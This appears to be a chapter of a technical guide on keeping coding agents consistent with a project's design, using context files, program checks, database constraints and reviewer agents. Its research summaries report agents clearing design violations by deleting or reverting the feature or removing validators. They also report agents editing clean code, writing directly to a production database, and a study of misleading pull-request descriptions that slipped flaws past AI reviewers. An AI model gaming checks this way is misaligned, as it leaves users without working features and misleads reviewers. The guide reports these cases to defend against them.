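Some evidence suggests that a written plan helps even when the agent also has architecture documents. *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026) reports three experiments with one kind of agent. Architecture documents substantially improved how well the code conformed to the design, and adding an explicit implementation plan made the code more modular and its main use case more likely to work. The experiments don't show how often an approver would notice a bad plan, and someone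 who approves 30 plans a day will probably start to skim them.

### How accurate context files are

An error in a context file reaches every session that loads it. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. They checked 41,090 path claims, which name a file or folder in the project, and 184 dependency rules, which restrict what some part of the code may import.

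The maps were good. A program couldn't find 5.3% of the paths, but many of these were examples, placeholders or other text that made no claim about the project. In a sample checked by hand, 42% were real errors:

```
real errors = 5.3% × 0.42 ≈ 2.2% of path claims
```

The figure for READMEs, which projects write for people, was 3.5%. When someone moved or deleted a path, the context file was usually either corrected in the same commit or left wrong for a long time. At the end of the study, 39% of the claims that had gone stale were still uncorrected, and had been wrong for a median of 59 days. A pull request that moves a folder should therefore also update the map.

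The rules were much less accurate. Of the 184, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In 26 of these cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One project had a rule against importing `encoding/json` in business code, which already contained 107 such imports. Only four rules held at first and broke later. The true share may be above 18%, because when the researchers rechecked 40 rules that the program had passed, they found it had missed a breach in 5 of them.

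So the code mostly didn't match these rules even when they were written. Teams seem to have written down the architecture they wanted, often while moving away from an old library, without noting that the code didn't follow it yet.

Ghimire and Damian also looked at what happened after the rules existed. They found 7,480 commits that touched code covered by a rule, and split them by whether they carried a visible trace of a coding agent, such as a co-author line:

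| | Agent-assisted commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that touched covered code | 1,728 | 5,752 |
| Commits that added a breach | 5 | 9 |
| Share | 0.29% | 0.16% |

The agent-assisted rate is about 1.8 times the other, but the difference rests on 14 breaches in total and isn't statistically significant. Comparing commits within the same projects gave an odds ratio of 2.6, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a very large one. Ghimire and Damian roughly estimate that detecting a 1.8-fold difference would take about 54,000 commits.

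Both rates are low, but this is only partly reassuring. The commits were already in the project's history, so they exclude much of what reviewers rejected. The program also checked only imports, so it would have counted a commit that wrote customer data to a plain text file as clean.

### When a rule and the code disagree

Nobody has tested whether an agent follows a rule against importing a library when every file in the folder it opens imports that library. Ghimire and Damian suggest this as a future experiment. In the closest existing experiment, McMillan put an instruction in one file and a contradictory one in another. Agents followed the first instruction in 64.1% of cases with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. But a hundred working examples in the code may influence an agent more than a single contradictory instruction does.

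It is safer to remove the conflict, starting before the rule goes into the file. For the rule about database drivers, one command lists most existing breaches in the shop's Python code:

```
git grep -nE "(import|from) (sqlite3|psycopg)" -- '*.py' ':!repositories/'
```

If it prints nothing, the rule holds for ordinary imports of those two drivers. If it prints matches, someone who knows the project has to decide what they mean:

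| Why the code breaks the rule | What to do |
|---|---|
| The rule is out of date | Change or delete it, and update the decision record |
| The exception is deliberate | Name the exempt file in the rule and give the reason |
| The team is partway through a migration | State the target, where the old code remains, and what new code must do |
| The breach is a mistake | Keep the rule and fix the code as a separate task |

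Migrations need the most care, because the old design may still be the more common one in the code. In the freeCodeCamp handbook's case, an agent used the MongoDB login check for three new endpoints while the team was moving to MySQL. A rule for that project could have changed like this (the paths are invented):

```
Before:  Use MySQL, not MongoDB.

After:   We are moving from MongoDB to MySQL.
         New endpoints must use the login check in `auth/mysql/`.
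         Endpoints in `api/old/` still use MongoDB. Do not copy them,
         and do not convert them unless the task asks for it.
```

The first version misdescribes the project, and an agent that took it literally might start converting old endpoints in the middle of an unrelated task. The second version specifies which code to imitate. Someone should delete the exception once the migration ends, or later agents will take it as permission to break the rule.

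Some conflicts will go unnoticed until an agent runs into them. For these, the context file can include a general instruction to follow the rule in new code, leave the old code alone, and list the conflict in the plan. The person who approves the plan then sees the conflict before the agent writes any code.

### Does written guidance change what agents do?

The experiments seem to contradict each other. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) found that context files didn't significantly change how many tasks agents solved, and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that rules help, but that random rules help as much as carefully chosen ones. Canedo and Cervantes and colleagues found large benefits from describing the architecture.

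Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured:

| Study | Task | Measure | Result with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Bug fixes and features in existing Python projects | Tests passed | No significant change |
| Khatri | 17 real tasks from three projects | Tests passed | No measurable change |
| Zhang and colleagues | Python bug fixes that the agent solved only sometimes | Tests passed | Somewhat better, whatever the rules |
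| Canedo | A new system built from a specification | A model's score for the result, including its design | 8.42 out of 10, up from 5.08 |
| Cervantes and colleagues | Code generation with one kind of agent | Conformance to the architecture | Substantially better |
| McMillan | Five tasks in an existing web project | Functions with a required comment | 45–84%, depending on the task, up from 0% |

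Context files had a large effect in studies that checked whether the agent followed the guidance, but little effect in studies that counted passing tests. Passing tests are weak evidence that code follows the design, so a context file could prevent every swap of PostgreSQL for SQLite and still look useless in a study that counts only passing tests.

Gloaguen and colleagues also have good evidence that agents follow what they read. When a context file mentioned the package tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. However, agent-generated files raised costs by 20% to 23% because the agents explored and tested more. Agents also solved significantly more tasks with files written by developers than with generated ones (p = 0.038), so a person should write the file, or at least cut down the agent's draft.

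In the same study, repository overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files any sooner. That is a reason to keep the map short, but not to drop it. The line about `notifications/` is there to prevent a duplicate, and Gloaguen and colleagues didn't measure whether overviews prevent duplication.

Khatri attributed the lack of effect to agents failing through poor implementation rather than ignorance of the repository. The saved searches are the reverse case, because the coder wrote competent code but was missing one fact.

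### Prohibitions and positive instructions

Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code on 58 issues that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% of them without rules, and 63.8% with either a curated set of rules or rule files picked at random from GitHub. They suggest that any set of instructions makes the model work more carefully. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Claude Code solved 60.3% of the same issues without rules in another of their experiments.

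They then tested a set of 18 rules on 35 issues, removing one rule at a time. The three rules that clearly helped were all prohibitions. The share of issues the agent solved fell by 20 percentage points without "do not refactor unrelated code", by 8.6 points without the rule against new dependencies, and by 5.7 points without the rule against changing unrelated files. The four rules that did harm were all positive instructions, such as "follow the existing code style".

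People often base advice on this finding, but it is fragile. The pattern disappears if only effects above ten points count. The rule against new dependencies also did badly in a separate test. Given only that rule, the agent failed 4 of 17 issues it normally solved, compared with about two failures expected by chance.

Architecture rules scored lowest of the five types tested, at 53.4%, although the differences between types could be chance too. Zhang and colleagues give "use the repository pattern" as an example of such a rule, which any project could adopt. They left out the 65% of their collected rules that were project-specific. The study therefore supports a mild preference for prohibitions, but it can't show whether a project-specific one such as "do not keep customer data outside PostgreSQL" works.

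### Describing a whole architecture

Canedo's experiment is more relevant because it scored the design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a small task-management service three times from a list of features and three times from the same list plus a prose description of the architecture. The services were supposed to communicate only through an event bus, a component that passes messages between them.

All six versions had every required route, but the three built from features alone had no event bus. The judging model, also Sonnet 4.6, gave those three an average of 3.00 out of 10 for following the architecture, compared with 7.67 for the others.

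The comparison was set up in a way that favours guidance, since no agent could know about an event bus that nobody had mentioned. An automatic check also found a far smaller gap (96.8% compliance against 100%) than the judge did. The experiment does show clearly that a working program gives no sign that the intended design is missing.

The format of the description hardly mattered for Sonnet but mattered a lot for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the routes when the architecture was described in prose, and 100% when it was given as TypeScript interfaces, which declare in code what functions each part must offer. A team that uses a cheap model as its coder could try putting function signatures in the plan. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro got its lowest score from the judge with TypeScript interfaces.

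### Rules that fade during a session

McMillan measured whether agents obey an instruction every time it applies. The context file contained an instruction for Claude Code to begin each new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Most functions had the comment when the file was present, and none did without it. Neither the length of the file (25 to 500 lines) nor the instruction's position in it made a detectable difference.

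Compliance did fall as sessions went on. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by an average of 5.6%, where the odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of an omission. If an agent starts at 80%, the average trend works out like this:

```
at the start:             0.80 / 0.20     = 4.0          → 80%
after 10 more functions:  4.0 × 0.944^10  ≈ 2.2          → 69%
after 20 more functions:  4.0 × 0.944^20  ≈ 1.3          → 56%
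```

Real sessions were less regular. One task showed no overall decline, while in another the odds fell by 17% with each function. McMillan noticed the trend only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

The type of task made a bigger difference. Agents added the comment to 71% of functions when they built a new analytics page and 45% when they reworked an existing sidebar. This compares just two tasks, but most work in an established project is more like the sidebar task.

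An agent is more likely to forget a comment required in every function than a choice of database, which it makes once. The result still suggests giving the coder one small feature per session and repeating the two or three relevant rules in the plan, instead of relying on a file the coder loaded at the start. Neither measure has been tested directly in this setting.

A team can test its own context file, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring such files and maintaining them like any other configuration. One way to test the file is to rerun five or ten past tasks in which an agent broke the design, several times each with the file and several times each without it. The team can then compare how many results break the design, as well as how many pass.

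Agents will still break some written rules. In SWE-Shield and SWE-Gate, stating the rule to agents reduced breaches but did not eliminate them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested one rules file on four coding agents and concluded that the file worked as advice and that its effect depended on the agent. A program therefore needs to check any rule that must hold every time.

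## Checking design rules by program

A conformance check is a program that compares code with stated design rules and reports violations. It gives the same result whichever model wrote the code, and it applies each rule whether or not a reviewer agent would have checked it. But it can test only rules that someone has written in a form a program can evaluate, and most of these concern imports and file locations.

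### From an import to a violation

An import is a line in which one file names another file, or a library, whose code it uses. Suppose the shop's `routes/orders.py` has `from repositories import orders` on line 3, although routes may call only services. A conformance check finds the breach in four steps:

1. It parses every source file and records what each import names and on which line.
2. It maps both ends of the import to layers, here `routes` and `repositories`.
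3. It looks the pair up in a list of allowed dependencies.
4. If the pair isn't on the list, it reports the file and line.

```
allowed = {"routes":       {"services"},
           "services":     {"repositories", "notifications"},
           "repositories": set()}

routes/orders.py:3: routes may not import repositories
```

The hard part of checking a design rule by program is matching imports and the rule's terms to the code they refer to. An import may use a relative path or a short name defined in the build settings, and someone has to decide which folders a rule about "the GUI" covers. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences with dependency rules in context files but could check only 176 of them against the code.

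The program flagged 51 rules as violated from the day they were written. In 15 of these cases, the program's version of the rule didn't match the original sentence, and in 2 more it had traced an import to the wrong place. When a new rule produces its first violations, someone should therefore check the rule before asking an agent to change the code.

Checkers also miss dependencies. In a benchmark that Ghimire and Damian cite, ten checkers found 77% of the dependencies on average.

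### From reflexion models to current tools

Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan published reflexion models, the method behind these tools, in 1995. An engineer describes the parts of a system and the dependencies between them, and maps the source files to those parts. A program then extracts the real dependencies and reports where the code and the description agree and where they differ.

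Later tools use written rules in place of the description. ArchUnit, which *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* gives as an example, runs architecture rules as automated tests. Import Linter does a similar job for Python. This is the rule about routes in its format:

```
[importlinter:contract:routes]
name = Routes must not use repositories directly
type = forbidden
source_modules = routes
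forbidden_modules = repositories
allow_indirect_imports = True
```

Without the last line, Import Linter would also reject the permitted path from `routes` through `services` to `repositories`.

Teams have seldom used such tools. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of 395 developers in which conformance checks were rare. They also cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations were gone four months later, and architects often changed the model instead of the code.

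Coding agents make the rules easier to write. Böckeler (2026), in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, had an agent write layer rules for dependency-cruiser, a checker for JavaScript and TypeScript, and reports that the tool's syntax would otherwise have taken much longer to learn. The error messages restated the whole layer structure. Agents later broke the rules a handful of times and used the messages to correct themselves. This is one developer's experience with one application.

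*ArchGuard-APR* (2026) builds the same kind of comparison into a multi-agent program-repair loop. People write and review the list of modules and allowed dependencies, because a wrong list can cause good code to be rejected. In *Architectural Guardrails for AI-Generated Code*, Valmis (2026) proposes more broadly that coding agents need a layer that holds a project's architectural decisions. A follow-up, *When Architecture Decisions Actually Apply*, summarises the proposal, which comes from a practitioner and starts from a composite of failures rather than a documented case.

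### Three checks for the saved searches

The SQLite module from the saved-searches example breaks three rules that a short program can test. The driver check allows only `repositories/` to import a database driver. The store check rejects any storage library that the team hasn't approved. The folder check rejects code in a new top-level folder.

```python
import ast, subprocess, sys

STORES   = {"psycopg", "sqlite3", "pymongo", "redis", "dbm", "shelve"}
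APPROVED = {"psycopg"}
FOLDERS  = {"routes", "services", "repositories", "migrations",
            "notifications", "tests", "checks", "main.py"}

def imports(path):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open(path).read())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            for item in node.names:
                yield item.name.split(".")[0], node.lineno
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level == 0:
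            yield node.module.split(".")[0], node.lineno

problems = []
files = subprocess.check_output(["git", "ls-files", "*.py"], text=True)
for path in files.splitlines():
    folder = path.split("/")[0]
    if folder not in FOLDERS:
        problems.append(f"{path}:1: '{folder}' is not an approved folder")
    for package, line in imports(path):
        if package in STORES and folder != "repositories":
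            problems.append(f"{path}:{line}: {package} outside repositories/")
        if package in STORES - APPROVED:
            problems.append(f"{path}:{line}: {package} is not approved")

print("\n".join(problems))
sys.exit(1 if problems else 0)
```

To run this by hand on the bad change, start with the path `storage/saved_searches.py`. The part before the slash is `storage`, which isn't in `FOLDERS`. Line 2 of the file reads `import sqlite3, time`, so the function `imports` returns `sqlite3` and `time`, both with line number 2. `time` isn't in `STORES`. `sqlite3` is, the folder isn't `repositories`, and `APPROVED` contains only `psycopg`. The program prints three problems and exits with an error:

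```
storage/saved_searches.py:1: 'storage' is not an approved folder
storage/saved_searches.py:2: sqlite3 outside repositories/
storage/saved_searches.py:2: sqlite3 is not approved
```

A single violation would have stopped this change, but the checks catch different mistakes. If the coder then moves the file into `repositories/`, only the store check still fails.

| Change | Driver check | Store check | Folder check |
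|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite module in `storage/` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The same module in `repositories/` | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A route that queries PostgreSQL directly | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A second mailer in `alerts/` | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| A second mailer in `services/` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Searches in a text file, written from `services/` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
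| SQLite loaded in `services/` by `importlib.import_module("sqlite3")` | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A storage library missing from `STORES`, used in `services/` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

To approve a new store or folder, someone adds its name to a list at the top of the program. The coder must not be able to do this itself, so the loop should run a copy of the program that the coder can't edit, or send every change to the program to a person. Existing breaches would make the program fail on every change, so the team needs to fix them or list them as exceptions before turning it on.

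### What the checks miss

The last four rows of the table pass every check, and the text file is the one most like the original mistake. It needs no driver and no new folder:

```python
# services/saved_searches.py
import json

def save(customer_id, query):
    with open("saved_searches.txt", "a") as f:
        f.write(json.dumps([customer_id, query]) + "\n")
```

On four servers, saving customer data in a local file fails in the same way as SQLite. The verifiers in *Constraint Decay* had the same gap. A search for `open(` would flag this code, but also code that only reads a settings file. Running the application's tests with a read-only disk is more reliable. Any attempt to save the data locally then causes an error, provided that a test exercises the feature.

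A stricter store check could reject every outside library that the team hasn't approved. It would catch unknown storage libraries, but every new package would need approval. The check would still have to ban `sqlite3` by name, because it comes with Python and isn't an outside library.

The second mailer, in `services/`, reimplements the first under new names. An import rule can catch it if both mailers use the email provider's library, because the team can allow only `notifications/` to import that library. If the new mailer calls the provider's web address directly, the rule won't catch it.

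Clone detection looks for the duplicated code itself. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) outlines methods that compare text, tokens (the words and symbols of the code) or syntax trees. A method that compares tokens can replace every name with a placeholder first, so renaming doesn't hide a copy:

```
for attempt in range(5):    →    for NAME in NAME(NUMBER):
for try_no in range(3):     →    for NAME in NAME(NUMBER):
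```

This could find the SQLite module's retry loop if it closely resembled the existing retry code. It probably wouldn't find a mailer that does the same job with differently structured code, which researchers call a Type-4 clone. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents produce more Type-4 clones than human developers do, yet reviewers react less negatively to agents' pull requests. Simple clone detectors therefore often miss agents' duplication. A match is only a reason to look at the code, since there may be good reasons to keep two similar functions separate.

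### Turning a context file into checks

Someone has to write all these rules in code. *ContextCov* automates this step. A language model reads a project's context file, rewrites each instruction as a statement that makes sense on its own, and generates a check for it. The rewriting must take headings into account, because "use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to the backend's tests.

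The type of check depends on the instruction:

| Instruction | How ContextCov enforces it |
|---|---|
| Never run a certain command | A wrapper script intercepts the command and blocks it |
| Never use a certain code pattern | A program searches the parsed code |
| One layer must not import another | A program searches a graph of the project's imports |
| Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model judges the change and can only warn |

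ContextCov interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" into a check that blocks the package managers npm, yarn and bun everywhere in the project. This will sometimes stop legitimate work, but the developer can read the generated check and reword the instruction.

Sharma, who developed ContextCov, tested it on 300 SWE-bench tasks from 12 Python projects. ContextCov generated 788 checks, which flagged 5,435 places in the existing code. People inspected a sample of 384 of these and judged 82.8% to be real violations.

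GPT-5.2 then attempted each task under three conditions, with the context file each time. It received no feedback in one, criticism of its change from a second model in another, and violations reported by the checks in the third. With either kind of feedback, it could revise its change up to five times.

| Feedback | Changes without violations | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
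| A second model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With the checks, the agent removed every violation of an architectural rule. It also resolved slightly more issues, so enforcing the rules didn't interfere with the task. But the same checks supplied the feedback and scored the result, which biases the evaluation in their favour. If a check implemented an instruction incorrectly, code that passed it still counted as following the instruction.

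For the second model, the paper reports identical results, 151 clean changes out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations, for both the executable checks and the model's own final verdict on the changes. One set of numbers may be a copying error, so this is weak evidence that a model's criticism makes compliance worse.

A model, not the maintainers, compiled the context files from each project's documentation and settings. A team that tries this should read each generated check before letting it block anything, especially since code already violates many context-file rules when someone writes them.

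### What to do with a violation

Glenn Gillen's *From prompt rules to failing tests* separates three things that a team can easily confuse. A check produces a finding, a gate blocks the commit or merge until the finding is gone, and a repair loop returns the finding to the agent for another attempt. A failed check on a build server doesn't become a repair loop until something passes the result back. In the coding loop outlined earlier, this takes two lines between the tests and the reviewer:

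```
violations = run_design_checks(diff)
if violations: feedback = violations; start next round
```

The reviewer then never spends a call on a change that breaks a rule the program can test.

Gillen ran a few hundred agent sessions with five models from two companies. Current models followed stated rules well, although Gillen had expected to show that written instructions don't work. But the same instruction file failed almost every time on a model from the previous generation. Sessions that broke the rules still passed every functional test and ended with clean summaries. An instruction may be enough today, but only a check would show if a change of model made it stop working.

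### Wynter's experiment

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) describes the most detailed test of whether agents repair design violations better when a checker reports them. The experiment used planted defects and CodeAssure, a checker sold by Wynter's employer, CodeAssure Labs.

Wynter prepared 30 pull requests, each adding a small feature, for ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Of these, 25 contained a total of 31 planted defects, and the other 5 had none. The defects included a data-layer module that imported a web route, console output in service code, and a new command without the test that the project requires.

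Three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, each worked on every pull request five times alone and five times with the checker. When working alone, a model received the repository and an instruction to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. With the checker, it received findings that gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but no patch. If violations remained, it could try once more.

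A run counted as a success only if every defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. Each percentage covers 125 runs.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Average cost, alone and with findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18, $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06, $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91, $1.73 |

All three differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), although the intervals are wide. Sonnet's gain could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 64 percentage points. Sonnet with findings repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost, excluding the checker's licence.

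Almost all the gains came from rules that aren't visible in the changed code. The next table counts repairs before they were tested for compilation. "Visible in the code" describes faults such as a renamed function whose callers still use the old name.

| Model | Visible in the code | Project convention | Architecture rule | Several defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 15 of 15 | 11 of 40 | 5 of 45 | 4 of 25 |
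| Haiku with findings | 11 of 15 | 38 of 40 | 35 of 45 | 23 of 25 |
| Sonnet alone | 15 of 15 | 20 of 40 | 19 of 45 | 5 of 25 |
| Sonnet with findings | 15 of 15 | 40 of 40 | 41 of 45 | 22 of 25 |
| Fable alone | 14 of 15 | 21 of 40 | 13 of 45 | 8 of 25 |
| Fable with findings | 15 of 15 | 40 of 40 | 45 of 45 | 25 of 25 |

All three models could repair most violations once they were told about them. When working alone, they failed mostly because they didn't have the rule, which is consistent with the argument that a missing rule is a main reason reviewer agents approve drift.

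Haiku's repairs in the first column fell from 15 to 11. In one pull request, four calls to a function lacked a new argument, and the checker reported only one of them. Haiku fixed only that call in four of its five runs, although it had fixed the problem every time when working alone. An agent that receives findings may treat them as complete, so it should also look for related problems.

The experiment is good evidence that located findings help when the checker knows the rules. It is weaker evidence of how large the gain would be in an ordinary project. CodeAssure had each project's rules, including the types of rule that Wynter planned to break, whereas most teams' rules are less complete. Wynter's team also wrote the scoring program, and the two workflows had different instructions and limits on attempts. Wynter has published the outcome of every run but shares the diffs and transcripts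 only under a confidentiality agreement.

### Deleting the feature to clear a violation

An agent can satisfy a design check by deleting the code that breaks the rule. If the coder removes `storage/saved_searches.py`, all three checks for the shop pass, but customers can no longer save searches.

In 44 of the 125 runs in Wynter's experiment where Fable worked alone, it removed every defect but also deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added, or reverted the change. If the score had measured only whether the defects were gone, Fable would have received 80% instead of 45%.

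CodeAssure includes a deletion check, which reports a violation when a file that the pull request added has disappeared. Wynter ran the experiment again with this check turned off:

| Runs that removed the feature, of 125 | Haiku | Sonnet | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| With findings, deletion check off | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| With findings, deletion check on | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Without the deletion check, reporting violations reduced deletions little or not at all for Haiku and Sonnet. Even so, 54% of Haiku's repairs succeeded, as did 70% of Sonnet's and 85% of Fable's. Turning on the deletion check raised these shares by 15, 21 and 8 percentage points, though the increase for Fable could be due to chance. Most of the gain over working alone therefore came from the other findings.

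The check looks only at whole files. In 21 Python repairs, the agent kept the file but removed a validator (code that checks incoming data) because it contained the forbidden import. The code then passed the layering rule, but nothing validated the data.

A team can build a simple version with Git. After each repair, this command lists files that existed before it and are now gone, where `BEFORE` stands for the commit that the checks rejected:

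```
git diff --name-only --diff-filter=D BEFORE HEAD
```

A listed file isn't always a mistake. For example, the right way to repair the saved searches is to delete the SQLite module and add a new file in `repositories/`. The loop should therefore require a replacement and run feature tests that the coder can't edit, such as one that saves a search and reads it back.

### Copilot and the free tools

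Wynter also tested GitHub Copilot's code review, giving Haiku and Sonnet its comments instead of the checker's findings. This test excluded one of the 25 defective pull requests, because Copilot repeatedly failed to review it, and ran each of the other 24 three times.

| Model | Repaired alone | With Copilot's comments | With CodeAssure's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 32% | 69% |
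| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 46% | 90% |

Copilot's comments made no significant difference. But Copilot ran with its default settings and had no project rules beyond what the repository already contained, while CodeAssure had all of them. Copilot's review also led to one repair session, and CodeAssure's led to as many as two. The comparison shows how little a general review helps when the reviewer doesn't know the rule, but it didn't test Copilot with the rules in its instructions.

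On the clean pull requests, agents that reviewed the change on their own usually edited it. Haiku changed code in 16 of 25 runs and Sonnet in all 25. Fable changed code in 20 and removed the feature in the other 5. After Copilot's comments, both Haiku and Sonnet edited clean code in 12 of 15 runs. CodeAssure reported nothing that needed fixing, and the agents changed no code in all 75 runs. The instructions partly explain this difference, since an agent told to fix reported findings has nothing to do when there are none.

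Wynter ran nine free tools without extra configuration, including Semgrep, SonarQube Community, Pylint and ESLint, and together they detected 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its companion tool Clippy found 6 of those 8, partly because three of the planted dependencies created a cycle between packages, which the compiler rejects. CodeAssure detected all 31, though in 7 cases it reported only some of the affected lines.

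Most of the 23 missed defects broke rules specific to one project, which no general tool includes by default. Several of the free tools accept custom rules, so a team that writes its own rules, like the three written for the shop, may get much of the benefit without buying a checker, but Wynter didn't test this.

### Rules that the database enforces

Checks on code can't control every write to a database, because an agent may write directly to the production system, as one did during the concert in Meiklejohn's music app. A rule in the database applies to every program and agent that writes to it.

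PostgreSQL can already enforce many simple rules. The right version of the saved searches could use this table:

```sql
CREATE TABLE saved_searches (
    customer_id integer NOT NULL
                REFERENCES customers (id) ON DELETE CASCADE,
    query       text NOT NULL,
    UNIQUE (customer_id, query)
);
```

PostgreSQL will reject duplicate searches and searches linked to a customer who doesn't exist, and it will delete a customer's searches along with the account, so agents don't have to remember these rules.

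Rules that span several rows or tables are harder to enforce. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, argue that databases should enforce these too, because agents increasingly write to them with code that nobody reviews or keeps. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write commands for a university database whose schema left out six of the university's rules. One of these rules limited each instructor to five advisees.

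When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers checked anything. That is unsurprising, since the models had little to go on. The 60 answers to prompts that stated all six rules are more informative:

| What the command did | Answers |
|---|---|
| Changed nothing if the rule would be broken, without an error | 40 |
| Checked the rule and raised an error | 15 |
| Ignored the rules | 4 |
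| No answer | 1 |

The silent commands are a problem because the calling program may report success when the database stored nothing. Checking first isn't enough either, because two requests that arrive together can both count four advisees and both add one, leaving the instructor with six. Preventing this requires a suitable lock or PostgreSQL's strictest transaction setting with retries, which only one of the 60 answers used. Kalumin and Deshpande judged the commands by reading them, without running them.

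Kalumin and Deshpande then built a PostgreSQL extension that keeps a small index for each complex rule and locks the affected values during a write. With 256 simultaneous clients, it ran at 79% to 99% of the speed of a database without the rules, which suggests that such enforcement is fast enough for practical use. The extension is still a prototype. They wrote the code for each rule by hand, and a program can bypass the rules by sending ordinary SQL instead of calling the extension's functions.

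PostgreSQL's built-in constraints don't have that gap, so a team can use them now for any rule that the constraints can express. But they can't protect data that an agent has put in a SQLite file instead, so the store check is still necessary.

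## What to give the reviewer agent and what to ask it

A second mailer in `services/` passes all three of the shop's conformance checks, so a reviewer has to search for the existing code it duplicates. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) divides the work the same way, with programs enforcing dependencies first and AI review covering drift from design intent that nobody has yet turned into an enforceable rule.

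### Inputs

The reviewer should start in a fresh session with these inputs:

| Input | Reason |
|---|---|
| The original request, in the user's words | The plan may already contain a misreading |
| The approved plan | It names the store, the modules to reuse and any new packages |
| The context file and relevant decision records | The reviewer can't apply a rule it hasn't seen |
| The whole repository, with a search tool | The code that the change duplicates isn't in the diff |
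| The diff, plus test and check results from the loop's own run | The coder's claim that its tests passed isn't proof |

Teams most often leave the project's rules out of what they give the reviewer agent. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request in which a human reviewer asked for `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` in place of `IS_COLAB` because the rest of the project did it that way. Both versions are reasonable Python, and a reviewer who sees only the patch has no reason to prefer either.

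The reviewer should not get the coder's own account of the change, including its conversation, its closing summary and any pull request description it wrote. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that carefully worded descriptions could get known security holes past AI reviewers, and that the reviewers caught all the relevant holes they had missed once the descriptions were removed. Those descriptions were attacks. A coder's summary is usually honest, but it also presents the change in a good light.

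Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 changes by coding agents, with and without the record of the agent's session. They scored its reviews against 882 problems that a model had listed by comparing each change with a reference solution.

| What the reviewer got besides the repository and diff | Listed problems found |
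|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record | 25.9% |
| The full record, consulted only after a first look at the code | 27.1% |
| The full record, from which it first picked useful evidence | 27.8% |
| Only the messages from the record | 29.0% |
| A list of questions drawn from the record, each tied to an event in it | 30.4% |

Part of the gain may come from the task description, because the reviewers in the first row didn't get that either. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms. But one of their examples shows how the record can help. A coder had written that its new code would still call the custom conversion functions users had registered. The reviewer registered one, ran the new code and found that it didn't call the function.

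The coder's account is therefore useful as a list of claims to test. The safest order, shown in the third row, is for the reviewer to judge the code first and then read the account to find untested assumptions. This cost $0.71 to $1.06 per change, about twice as much as a review without the account. A team that wants only one pass should give the reviewer the request but not the account.

### The review, step by step

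A prompt for the design review could read:

```
You have the request, the approved plan, the design rules, the diff
and the whole repository. Do not edit any file.

1. List every new file, every new dependency, and every place where
   the change keeps data (tables, files, caches, queues, logs).
2. For each item, search the repository for something that already
   does the same job. Give your search terms and what they found.
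3. List every existing test that the change edits or deletes. Name
   the part of the request that requires each edit.
4. Compare each item with the plan and the rules. Return BREACH,
   NO BREACH or CANNOT TELL.
5. For each BREACH, cite the file and line, the rule or existing code
   it conflicts with, and what will go wrong.
6. If no rule settles the matter, return CANNOT TELL and write a
   question for a person. Do not invent a rule.

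Put everything else under SUGGESTIONS. They never block the change.
```

The first two steps force the reviewer to look outside the diff. Without them, it may read 200 tidy lines and see no reason to search further. Asking for a full list of issues also seems to make extra code more useful to a reviewer. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, adding the best-performing choice of surrounding code raised one measure of review quality by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed every issue, but by only 1.16 when it named just the main one.

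Citations let someone check a finding quickly. They also guard against vague suspicion, which can lead a reviewer to reject acceptable patches. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small Llama model received unchecked automatic warnings, such as "patch modifies test files", and rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026) describes a project that asked its reviewer for a similar format: the problem, a concrete failure scenario and a proposed correction.

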